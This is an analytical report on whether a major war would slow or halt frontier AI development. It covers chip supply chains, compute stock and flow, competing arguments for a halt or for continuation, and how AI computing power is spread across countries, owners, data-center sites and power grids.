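# Whether a major war would slow or halt frontier AI development, and what the concentration of computing power changes

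## How frontier AI is made and what it runs on

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. That work requires computing power, or compute, which depends on specialized chips, the few factories that make them, the buildings that hold them and the electricity that powers them. A major war could destroy some of these or cut the trade that links them, but it could also lead governments to spend heavily on them. How far a war would set frontier AI back depends a good deal on which of these resources developers need every day and how long each takes to replace.

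### Training, experiments and inference

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a file containing a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text, and after every batch of predictions the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens in runs that can exceed 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

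Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry's models and hardware, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5×10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The length of runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a team that starts later can use better chips and methods. This puts a rough ceiling on one kind of wartime loss, since a developer that lost a run and all its saved copies would lose months of computing rather than years.

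Post-training follows pre-training, and a large part of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores the attempt. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and chips run further below their top speed during this work than during pre-training.

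Before a big training run, developers train many small models to learn which data, designs and settings work, because a mistake in a run lasting months is very expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such tests essential in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models. These final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The final runs' share of the computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending, because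 experiments leave chips idle more often.

Three companies are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, a developer left after an attack with just enough chips for one large run would be worse off than it looked, because it could no longer find out what to put into that run. A developer that already knows what works, however, can skip much of the searching. Denain and Wu make this point about companies catching up with the leaders, and it would apply equally to a team rebuilding its own model after losing its hardware.

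Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks, is the other big use of compute. It produces the revenue and runs continuously. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference for around a billion users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to press figures that Epoch AI collected. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so a developer short of chips could turn customers away and continue its research for as long as it had another source of money.

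### Who does the work

The five developers whose compute Epoch AI follows most closely are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). All belong to American companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from smaller cloud firms and from hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that own most large data centers.

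The strongest followers are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which often publish their models' parameters for anyone to run. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led all open models on tests of hacking skill and matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These companies use far less hardware than the leaders. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But they may be keeping up partly by training on output from the leaders' models. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Followers would lose this source of training material if the leaders stopped.

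### One chip, from design to data center

These chips are AI accelerators, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia sells the most. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium.

Designing a new AI chip takes a company like Nvidia a year or more and requires skilled engineers and specialized software. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy institute IAPS, explains that the fab (the plant that will make the chip) supplies a kit describing what one particular manufacturing process can do, and the engineers design for that process. A company that loses its fab therefore cannot just send the same design files to another fab.

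The fab then prints the design onto silicon wafers 300 millimeters across. Machines lay down a layer of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etch away part of the material beneath, and repeat the cycle, for hundreds of steps in all. The fab needs extremely pure wafers, masks, special gases and chemicals, and steady conditions. For the finest patterns, it also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. A new fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes several years to build, according to Fortune (2026).

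The processor needs memory fast enough to supply it with data. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. They ship it to TSMC for advanced packaging, in which machines set the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon, with wiring dense enough for data to pass between them at full speed. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. After the finished chip is tested, other firms mount it on a board, the board in a server and the server in a rack.

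Finished chips go into a data center, which must supply electricity, cooling and a network fast enough for thousands of them to work on one model. Builders can take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The stage that holds back the rest has changed almost every year. Packaging was the tightest in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the HBM shortage will last through 2027. HBM now makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components. Processor wafers have been easier to get because AI uses a much smaller share of them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the remaining wafers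 went into phones, PCs and networking gear. If some wafer capacity disappeared, AI companies could outbid the phone makers for what was left, but they couldn't do the same for HBM and packaging because hardly anyone else is buying them. There will also likely be fewer wafers to bid away from other buyers as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to a finer manufacturing process, known as 3nm, and AI takes a larger share of advanced wafers.

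Even without disruptions, a finished AI chip ships about 16 weeks after the fab makes its processor and about 8 weeks after packaging. These figures are approximate, as Epoch AI elsewhere assumes 12 weeks for the first interval. Installation then takes a few weeks to a few months. If every fab stopped production but packaging continued, new AI chips would keep arriving for three or four months.

### Counting chips and counting watts

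A chip from 2026 does several times the work of one from 2022, so a plain count of chips means little. Analysts convert instead to H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take each type's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers), divide by the H100's rate, multiply by the number of chips of that type, and add up:

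$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \cdot \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on the chips' specifications on paper and ignores memory speed and the links between chips, which matter a lot for some work. For example, over a recent year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's estimate, while compute as ordinarily measured grew 2.6-fold.

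Data centers, by contrast, are usually measured by power, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). A site's grid connection and cooling set its power capacity in advance, whatever chips its owner later installs. Outsiders can also find this figure more easily, from permits, satellite images or the companies themselves. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Cooling, networking and other uses bring the site's total to two to two and a half times what its chips draw, so a one-gigawatt site holds roughly 400,000 to 500,000 such chips.

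Converting power capacity into H100-equivalents requires a guess about which chips are installed. OpenAI has disclosed only its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the capacity added each year runs roughly the mix of chips Nvidia was selling that year, which gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An Amazon campus that serves Anthropic and runs mostly on Amazon's own Trainium chips has 1.1 gigawatts but only about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Losing one site can therefore remove a good deal more computing power than losing another with the same power rating.

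### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the AI chips already installed and working, and the compute flow is the new chips that arrive in a given period. The AI Index estimates that the cumulative total was 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its count for the last quarter looks incomplete. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that about 20 million had been sold, of which 12 to 16 million were already running. The five leading developers used about 6 million of those.

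According to Epoch AI, growth in the compute added each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which still doubles it every nine months. Because growth is this fast, the newest chips make up most of the total compute. In the AI Index's series, designers delivered 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, more than the total for all quarters up to the middle of 2024.

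A war could damage the existing stock of AI chips but not the flow of new ones, or the reverse, with very different results. In round numbers close to the real ones, the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, with 30 million more due in the first year and 75 million in the second.

| What the war does | Stock at once | After one year | After two years | Shortfall after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
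| Nothing | 20 million | 50 million | 125 million | none |
| Destroys a quarter of the stock | 15 million | 45 million | 120 million | 4% |
| Stops the flow | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million | 84% |
| Does both | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million | 88% |

Bombed data centers would make the news on the first day, but in this example new deliveries would replace the lost chips in two months. Stopping deliveries would have no effect on the first day, but by the second year it would reduce the number of available chips far more than the bombing would.

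The example is too optimistic about the second row and slightly too pessimistic about the third. Replacement chips need a working site, and a destroyed one may take as long to rebuild as it took to build. In the third row, chips already in production when the fabs stopped would add up to about 9 million if packaging survived, though older chips would gradually wear out without replacements. Developers can also keep experimenting and training new models with a fixed amount of compute, as Epoch AI points out in discussing a peacetime slowdown, and 20 million H100-equivalents is about three times what the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

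## What counts as a major war, a slowdown and a halt

If a war stopped every chip fab while 20 million H100-equivalents kept running, some people would say it had halted AI development and others would say it had only slowed it. They might agree on every fact but mean different things by "halt" and "slow".

### Slowdown, halt and relocation

A slowdown means that frontier AI reaches a given level of capability later than it would have without the war. Write $t_0(c)$ for the date at which some model would have reached level $c$ in peacetime, and $t_w(c)$ for the date at which one reaches it with the war. The delay is

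$$D(c) = t_w(c) - t_0(c)$$

and it can differ from one level to the next. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a war halved that pace, a model 14 points better than the best pre-war one would take two years instead of one, and a model 28 points better would take four years instead of two. The delay would be one year at the lower level and two at the higher. If all work instead stopped for six months and then resumed at the old pace, every later model would come six months late.

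Once a war has happened, nobody can observe when a given AI advance would have come in peacetime, so any estimate of the delay rests on a forecast. If investors were about to cut AI spending anyway, an analyst who assumed steady growth would blame too much of the delay on the war.

A halt means that no developer anywhere improves on the best pre-war model for two years. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is longer than any peacetime standstill on the index. GPT-4 led the index for longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI released it in March 2023 and had surpassed it with o1-mini by September 2024, so it led for 18 months at most.

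Relocation means frontier development continues in another country, under another owner or in secret. It will often slow development, since moving takes time. If the relocated work produces something better within the two years, it does not count as a halt.

Some cases are harder to classify because public releases don't always track progress. Suppose the American government took over the leading developers in the first month of a war and nobody released a new model for three years. Public rankings would be flat, but this would be a halt only if the government's own models had also stopped improving. Outsiders would have to judge from indirect signs, such as how much power the big data centers were drawing and who was getting the new chips. Conversely, a model that a company finished before the war and released a year into it would look like wartime progress.

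Or suppose that American work stopped and Chinese work did not. If Chinese models were six or seven months behind in general, as they are on tests of hacking skill, and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the world's best score would stay flat for about half a year, then rise again with a Chinese company in the lead. That would be relocation with a slowdown of about half a year, rather than a halt. The delay would be longer if losing the output of American models slowed the Chinese companies down. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post from 2026, describes a similar scenario in which economic warfare ends the American AI boom and China's industry leads the world by 2030 or earlier.

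Finally, armies and businesses might run the pre-war models on every surviving chip while nobody trained new ones. After two years this would still be a halt, even if AI had more users and more influence than ever. People can also get more out of an unchanged model by giving it better tools or more time for each task, and that wouldn't end a halt. But another round of reinforcement learning that made the model more capable would end it. A strict halt is therefore hard to meet, since any team with a copy of the best pre-war model and enough chips to train it further could end it.

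### Wars sorted by what they touch

In this report, a war is major if it takes away, or seriously threatens, something that frontier developers need and cannot soon replace. The definition leaves out the number of dead and the territory lost because they are a poor guide to how a war affects AI.

Wars away from the main AI powers mostly fail that test. The war in Ukraine has been enormous by other measures, but it has not disrupted the chips, fabs and data centers used for frontier AI. It may even have drawn money toward some kinds of AI. Chatham House calls Russia's 2022 invasion a major factor in renewed interest in military technology, and puts private investment in defense at more than $48 billion in 2025, with large sums going to AI and autonomous drone companies.

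A distant war can affect frontier AI by cutting supply routes, which can raise fuel prices or cause shortages of materials. The 2026 war in Iran is a recent example. Epoch AI judged that power prices in Asia would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip fabs, and they had risen about 70% by the time of its analysis. A war of this kind counts as major only if it disrupts supplies far more than the war in Iran had by then.

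A war over Taiwan would disrupt the supply of new chips but could leave chips already installed untouched. It would not have to involve an attack on the United States or even a landing on the island, since a blockade could also keep chips from leaving. A war between the United States and China with strikes on both homelands would also put installed chips at risk, along with power stations, networks and the people who develop AI. A nuclear exchange could destroy all of these, as well as the governments and economies needed to rebuild them.

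*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes wars over Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan merging into a single world war. A commenter on the paper adds that the end of trade between China and the United States, attacks on power grids and large-scale cyberwarfare could set back both countries' AI well before anyone used a nuclear weapon against a city.

### The argument for a halt

Several writers have made parts of the argument that war would stop frontier AI. Put together, it runs like this:

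1. Progress at the frontier needs growing compute.
2. Compute, and the plants that make more of it, sit in few places.
3. A major war would destroy those places or cut them off.
4. Nobody could make good the loss while the war lasted.
5. Governments would not or could not keep the work going by other means.

If developers need growing compute only to keep up their present pace, then losing it would slow development. It would halt development only if models would stop improving altogether without more chips.

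The essayist Gwern made an early version of the case in the early 2010s, in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips becoming more powerful for their price. Gwern was asking whether governments could delay the computer emulation of human brains by regulating chip factories, not forecasting a war. Gwern argues that hardware affects which kinds of AI people can build, that a few very expensive plants make the hardware, and that states (though not small groups) could shut those plants down. It follows that states could slow the whole field.

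Gwern's best point is that Moore's law had held for some 60 years without a major war reaching the countries that mattered most to it, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United States. This steady trend, though it looks very robust, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in wartime.

Gwern cites accidents as evidence of fragility, such as the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit a hub that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Shipments did not recover until September 2012, and prices took longer. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid about 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and did not pay so little again until September 2013. Industry observers had predicted a recovery within 3 to 12 months. Because storage prices had been halving every year, Gwern estimated the setback at two years and found no later burst of progress that made up for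 it.

The floods support the premise that losses take a long time to recover from. They are weaker evidence for a halt, because manufacturers kept selling drives and later released larger ones. Drive makers were also merging into just three companies, which probably kept prices high independently of the floods. Gwern also expected that damage confined to one country and its neighbors would delay chip progress by years rather than decades, because the industry would rebuild elsewhere.

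Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put a number on the danger. Their subject is transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten conditions for having it by 2043, estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply, which gives 0.4%. One of the ten is that war does not derail progress. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would push transformative AGI past that year at about 75%:

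$$P(\text{no derailment by war}) = 1 - 0.40 \times 0.75 = 0.70$$

They have in mind much more harm than ruined fabs. Armies could draft engineers and take chips for other military work. Investors could pull out at the mere threat of fighting. Many of the leading researchers live around San Francisco and London, and losing a few thousand of them could plausibly delay AI development by years. In their view, even a quick, bloodless seizure of Taiwan would drastically cut the world's chip production, because other countries would respond by halting trade with China.

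Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count a war as a derailment if it makes transformative AGI miss a deadline, so the remaining 30% includes delays as well as halts. They think that if AGI arrives by the deadline, it will probably arrive in the last five years before it, so a delay of two or three years could be enough to miss it. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to cut the estimate substantially.

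Their method has drawn more argument than their view of war. They acknowledge that multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps will almost always give a small answer. They believe they avoided two possible errors, which are overlooking other routes to the same result and judging each step on its own when the earlier steps have already made it likelier. But they give war, pandemics and economic depression separate factors of 70%, 90% and 95%, which multiply to about 60%, even though a great war could easily bring on a depression. If pandemics and depressions occurred only in futures that also had a great war, the combined figure would be 70%. Multiplication also works poorly where one input can replace another, as when better algorithms make up for missing chips. War still matters little to their final answer, since removing the risk of war entirely would raise it only from 0.4% to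 about 0.6%.

The argument for a halt depends on five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. A halt could also happen in other ways, for instance if investment collapsed even with every data center intact, so 33% would be the minimum chance of a halt.

### The argument for continuation

The opposing argument has four premises:

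1. Governments at war would treat frontier AI as decisive.
2. They could direct chips, power, money and skilled people to it.
3. Enough compute would survive.
4. Developers could improve their models with a fixed stock of chips.

If all four are true, frontier AI goes on, perhaps more slowly and perhaps somewhere else.

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive in the middle of a war, the result would be secret state projects like the Manhattan Project and attacks on fabs and data centers. That belief would therefore bring in government money but also make the facilities targets, and the post allows that mutual sabotage could delay AI significantly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that hacking will be one of the first AI skills to matter between states. A government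 already fighting in cyberspace would therefore have an immediate use for a better model.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders unintentionally give this side some support. They raise their estimate of the risk of war because they expect rival states to see an American AGI as a near-existential threat. States that believed this would have strong reason to protect their own AI programs. But a government can value AI highly and still stop training new models. If its generals expect the war to end within six months, they may want to use every chip to run existing models.

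Time would probably limit governments more than money, because chip factories take years to build. To show how hard these factories are to replace, Gwern noted that one then planned by TSMC would cost over $26 billion, about as much as the whole Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. Anthropic alone now spends at a rate that would cover that in less than a year, so a government could easily find the money. While new factories were being built, it could pool the remaining chips, and one commenter on the Taiwan post expects Washington to merge the leading companies to do this. The merged project would start with more chips than any one company had, but it could not then increase that number tenfold, as its planners might have hoped.

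The Taiwan post suggests that if both countries lost their fabs, the larger American stock of surviving compute might become an advantage. This assumes the data centers still work.

Most of both arguments could be true. The fabs might be lost for the whole war while developers kept improving models with the chips they had, in which case development would slow without halting. The disagreement is over whether enough chips would survive, whether models can keep improving without new ones, and whether governments would use the surviving chips for training. A halt also requires the work to fail in every country with a capable developer, since success in any one of them would mean that development continued.

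### How AI forecasts treat war

Published forecasts of AI progress are little help here, because many of them leave war out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. But respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast does not account for a war that seriously disrupts research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likewise makes its 2026 estimates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

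The Taiwan post criticizes forecasters for usually treating a war over Taiwan, when they include one, as a war about AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same forecasting group, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. The group also runs tabletop exercises that start from the scenario's April 2027. According to AI 2027, these always include cyberattacks, sometimes include an invasion of Taiwan and occasionally end in world war, and in most of them someone builds superintelligence by the end. The exercises show what players do under the designers' assumptions, including that AI is already advancing very fast when conflict begins.

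The post's author thinks war could easily come sooner and for older reasons, including China's military buildup, its slowing growth and Xi Jinping's wish for a legacy. The author accepts models that leave out outside shocks, but wants forecasters to state the omission and estimate how likely the shocks are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that the post had misrepresented how soon he expected advanced AI. The author corrected the post and granted that the argument matters less to anyone confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030.

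Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures imply, roughly, that someone who gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2042 in peacetime should lower that to 35% to account for war. But if their 40% risk of severe war is spread evenly over the 19 years from 2023, the risk in any three-year period is about 8%. A peacetime forecast for 2029 would then fall by less than a tenth, even if every such war delayed advanced AI past that date.

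## Where the world's AI computing power is

The argument for a halt assumes that compute sits in few places. That is true of countries, since the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. It is much less true of individual sites, as the largest one holds only about 4%. Ownership and electricity supply are concentrated in their own ways, and a war could leave one kind of concentration harmless while making another very costly. (Chip factories are far more concentrated than the data centers they supply.)

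### Countries

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) surveyed more than 500 large AI systems and estimated that about 75% of their computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It uses customs records, because most AI chips cross a border between the factory and the data center, together with data on chips that countries make for themselves. The older figure describes a sample of known machines, so the difference between 75% and 72% doesn't mean that the American share fell.

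The American share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that breaks down Epoch AI's data by year, puts it at 60 to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

Customs records don't measure smuggling reliably. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Smuggling makes China's total very uncertain but affects the American share less. Even if all 1.6 million had been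 wrongly counted as American, the United States would still have had over 60% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of China's known AI computing sites as lower bounds on its total, because the counts include only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

Companies can also use chips located in other countries. Current American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimates. A war could cut Chinese developers off from them even if no data center were damaged.

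### Owners

Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

These estimates start from chip makers' reported sales. Epoch AI divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Since some buyers' shares are quite uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and publishes the median and a range. Its *AI Chip Owners* adds that outside investors own part of some of this hardware, and that the figures for Chinese owners exclude smuggled chips.

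The hyperscalers' 71% and the American 72% cover different sets of chips. Oracle has a campus in Indonesia, for example, and the largest site in the United States belongs to SpaceXAI, which is not one of the five hyperscalers.

The US government could gain access to most of the world's AI compute by giving orders to five American companies, which would make it easier to pool chips in a war. If one of those companies went bankrupt, its chips would not be lost, since creditors could sell or rent them to someone else. Concentrated ownership therefore affects who would control compute in a war more than how much would survive.

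### Sites

No public register lists the world's AI data centers, so Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images. It then estimates what is inside. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much heat the owner expects. Analysts measure that equipment in satellite images and estimate its total cooling capacity, $C$, from the specifications of similar products. The rest of the calculation, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, is roughly

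$$P = \frac{C}{k}, \qquad \text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{P}{w} \cdot \frac{p}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $P$ is the power available to the computing equipment, known as IT power, and $k$ allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing by $w$, the power one chip needs, including its share of the server's and network's power, gives the number of chips. The last factor converts this number to H100-equivalents based on the chips' speed. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the types its owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened.

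Analysts can check satellite estimates against air-quality permits, which data centers usually need for their backup generators, because the applications often give the generators' capacity. For one Google building, the satellite method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. But the method first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI now expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

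Sites Epoch AI has not found are a bigger source of uncertainty. In September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By late November it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and it put their share at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The share rose only two percentage points partly because the world total was growing too. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings may also be harder to spot because they have no obvious cooling fans on the outside.

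The biggest sites are much better known. Epoch AI finds that the record for the most compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it since. Colossus 2, also SpaceXAI's, now leads with nearly 1.5 million. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Under announced plans, a Meta site would have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

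The largest site's share of the world's AI computing power has risen only slightly, because the rest has grown almost as fast. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install, and the largest site had 3% of them. If the total has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 38 million by late November 2026, and Colossus 2 has 4% of it. At the same growth rate, the Meta site would have between 3% and 4% of the total in 2028.

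### What the five largest sites hold

The five largest sites by compute are also the five largest by power. All are in the United States, in five different states.

| Site | Owner | Known users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
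| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Together they have 4.85 million H100-equivalents. To find their share of OpenAI's compute, start from its 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected that to grow about fourfold during 2026, which would give OpenAI roughly 6 million by late November. OpenAI uses Abilene and an unknown part of Atlanta. In millions of H100-equivalents, the shares are

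$$\text{World: } \frac{4.85}{38} \approx 13\% \qquad \text{OpenAI: from } \frac{1.02}{6} \approx 17\% \text{ to } \frac{1.02 + 0.77}{6} \approx 30\%$$

The lower figure for OpenAI excludes Atlanta, and the higher one includes all of it. The world total is also uncertain. If chips take six months to install rather than three, fewer are running, and the five sites have about 17% of those that are.

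Other developers have been more exposed than OpenAI. At the end of 2025, xAI had around 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites, both in Memphis. Anthropic had about 500,000 at New Carlisle, up to half of its total, which Epoch AI estimates at 1 million or more. New Carlisle has since grown by more than 60%, but Anthropic has spread its risk by renting so much elsewhere, from many owners, that the campus probably now accounts for less than a quarter of its total.

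### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, shows that the gap between large Chinese and American sites depends on whether it is measured in power or compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. In early November 2026, Epoch AI put the site's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's, but its latest, higher figure for Colossus 2 lowers the ratio to 5.5%.

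By power, however, Horinger is almost 14% as large as Colossus 2. The difference comes from the chips. Horinger runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, and gets about 40% as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. Xataka cites SemiAnalysis, a research firm, for the same ratio between Chinese and American sites of equal power.

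The estimate has had some independent checks. Epoch AI calculated 286 megawatts from the cooling equipment for four buildings, three of which were running. Two other calculations, based on the site's electrical equipment, gave 230 and 304 megawatts.

Horinger is Huawei's showpiece, but other Chinese sites are larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance. The campus is projected to reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, which would still be only about a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now.

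Official Chinese figures suggest a similar gap. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity in August, a petaflop being 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The report doesn't give their precision. The total equals about 183,000 H100-equivalents if the operations are 8-bit, or about 367,000 if they are 16-bit, which an H100 performs at half the speed. Epoch AI's estimates for just two of the region's campuses add up to 204,000, so the higher figure is more likely. Either way, one of China's main computing regions has between an eighth and a quarter of the capacity of a single site in Memphis.

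### One country, many sites

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power, but no single site has more than about 4%. The American share of the world's 38 million H100-equivalents is about 27 million, of which more than 22 million are outside the five largest sites. Every other site is smaller than Fairwater Atlanta, so the remainder must occupy at least 29 more sites. The true number is surely much higher. The other 94 sites on Epoch AI's list average about 130,000 H100-equivalents, counting some still under construction, and at that size the remainder would fill about 170 sites.

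An enemy would therefore have to destroy a great many buildings to remove most American compute. An economic collapse, a government order or a nuclear war would affect the whole country at once, so the number of buildings would not be an obstacle. The premise that compute sits in few places is a much better argument for a halt caused by one of these events than for a halt caused by scattered strikes.

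If all American compute were lost, the remaining 28% of the world's stock would still come to nearly 11 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 6 million that the five leading developers together used at the end of 2025. China may have around 3 million of these, nearly twice what OpenAI had then. But China's chips are split among many companies, and American hyperscalers own some of the sites in other countries. Whoever took over frontier development would also need skilled researchers and, ideally, a copy of the best model.

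### Regions and power grids

Separately listed sites can depend on the same electricity supply. Epoch AI counts its 99 sites by state rather than by grid, with 15 in Texas and 7 each in Ohio and Virginia. Most of Texas has its own grid, while Ohio and most of Virginia belong to PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states. A failure across either grid could affect around 15% of the listed sites, whereas destroying one campus would affect 1%. These are shares of sites, not of compute, and a power failure would idle the chips without destroying them.

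Some companies' data centers are also close together. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park near Columbus, Ohio, Epoch AI's analysts found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Google also has several campuses around Columbus. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, cites an estimate that they exceed a gigawatt in total, about half of it for AI. The same regional emergency may therefore affect all four companies, even though they own separate buildings.

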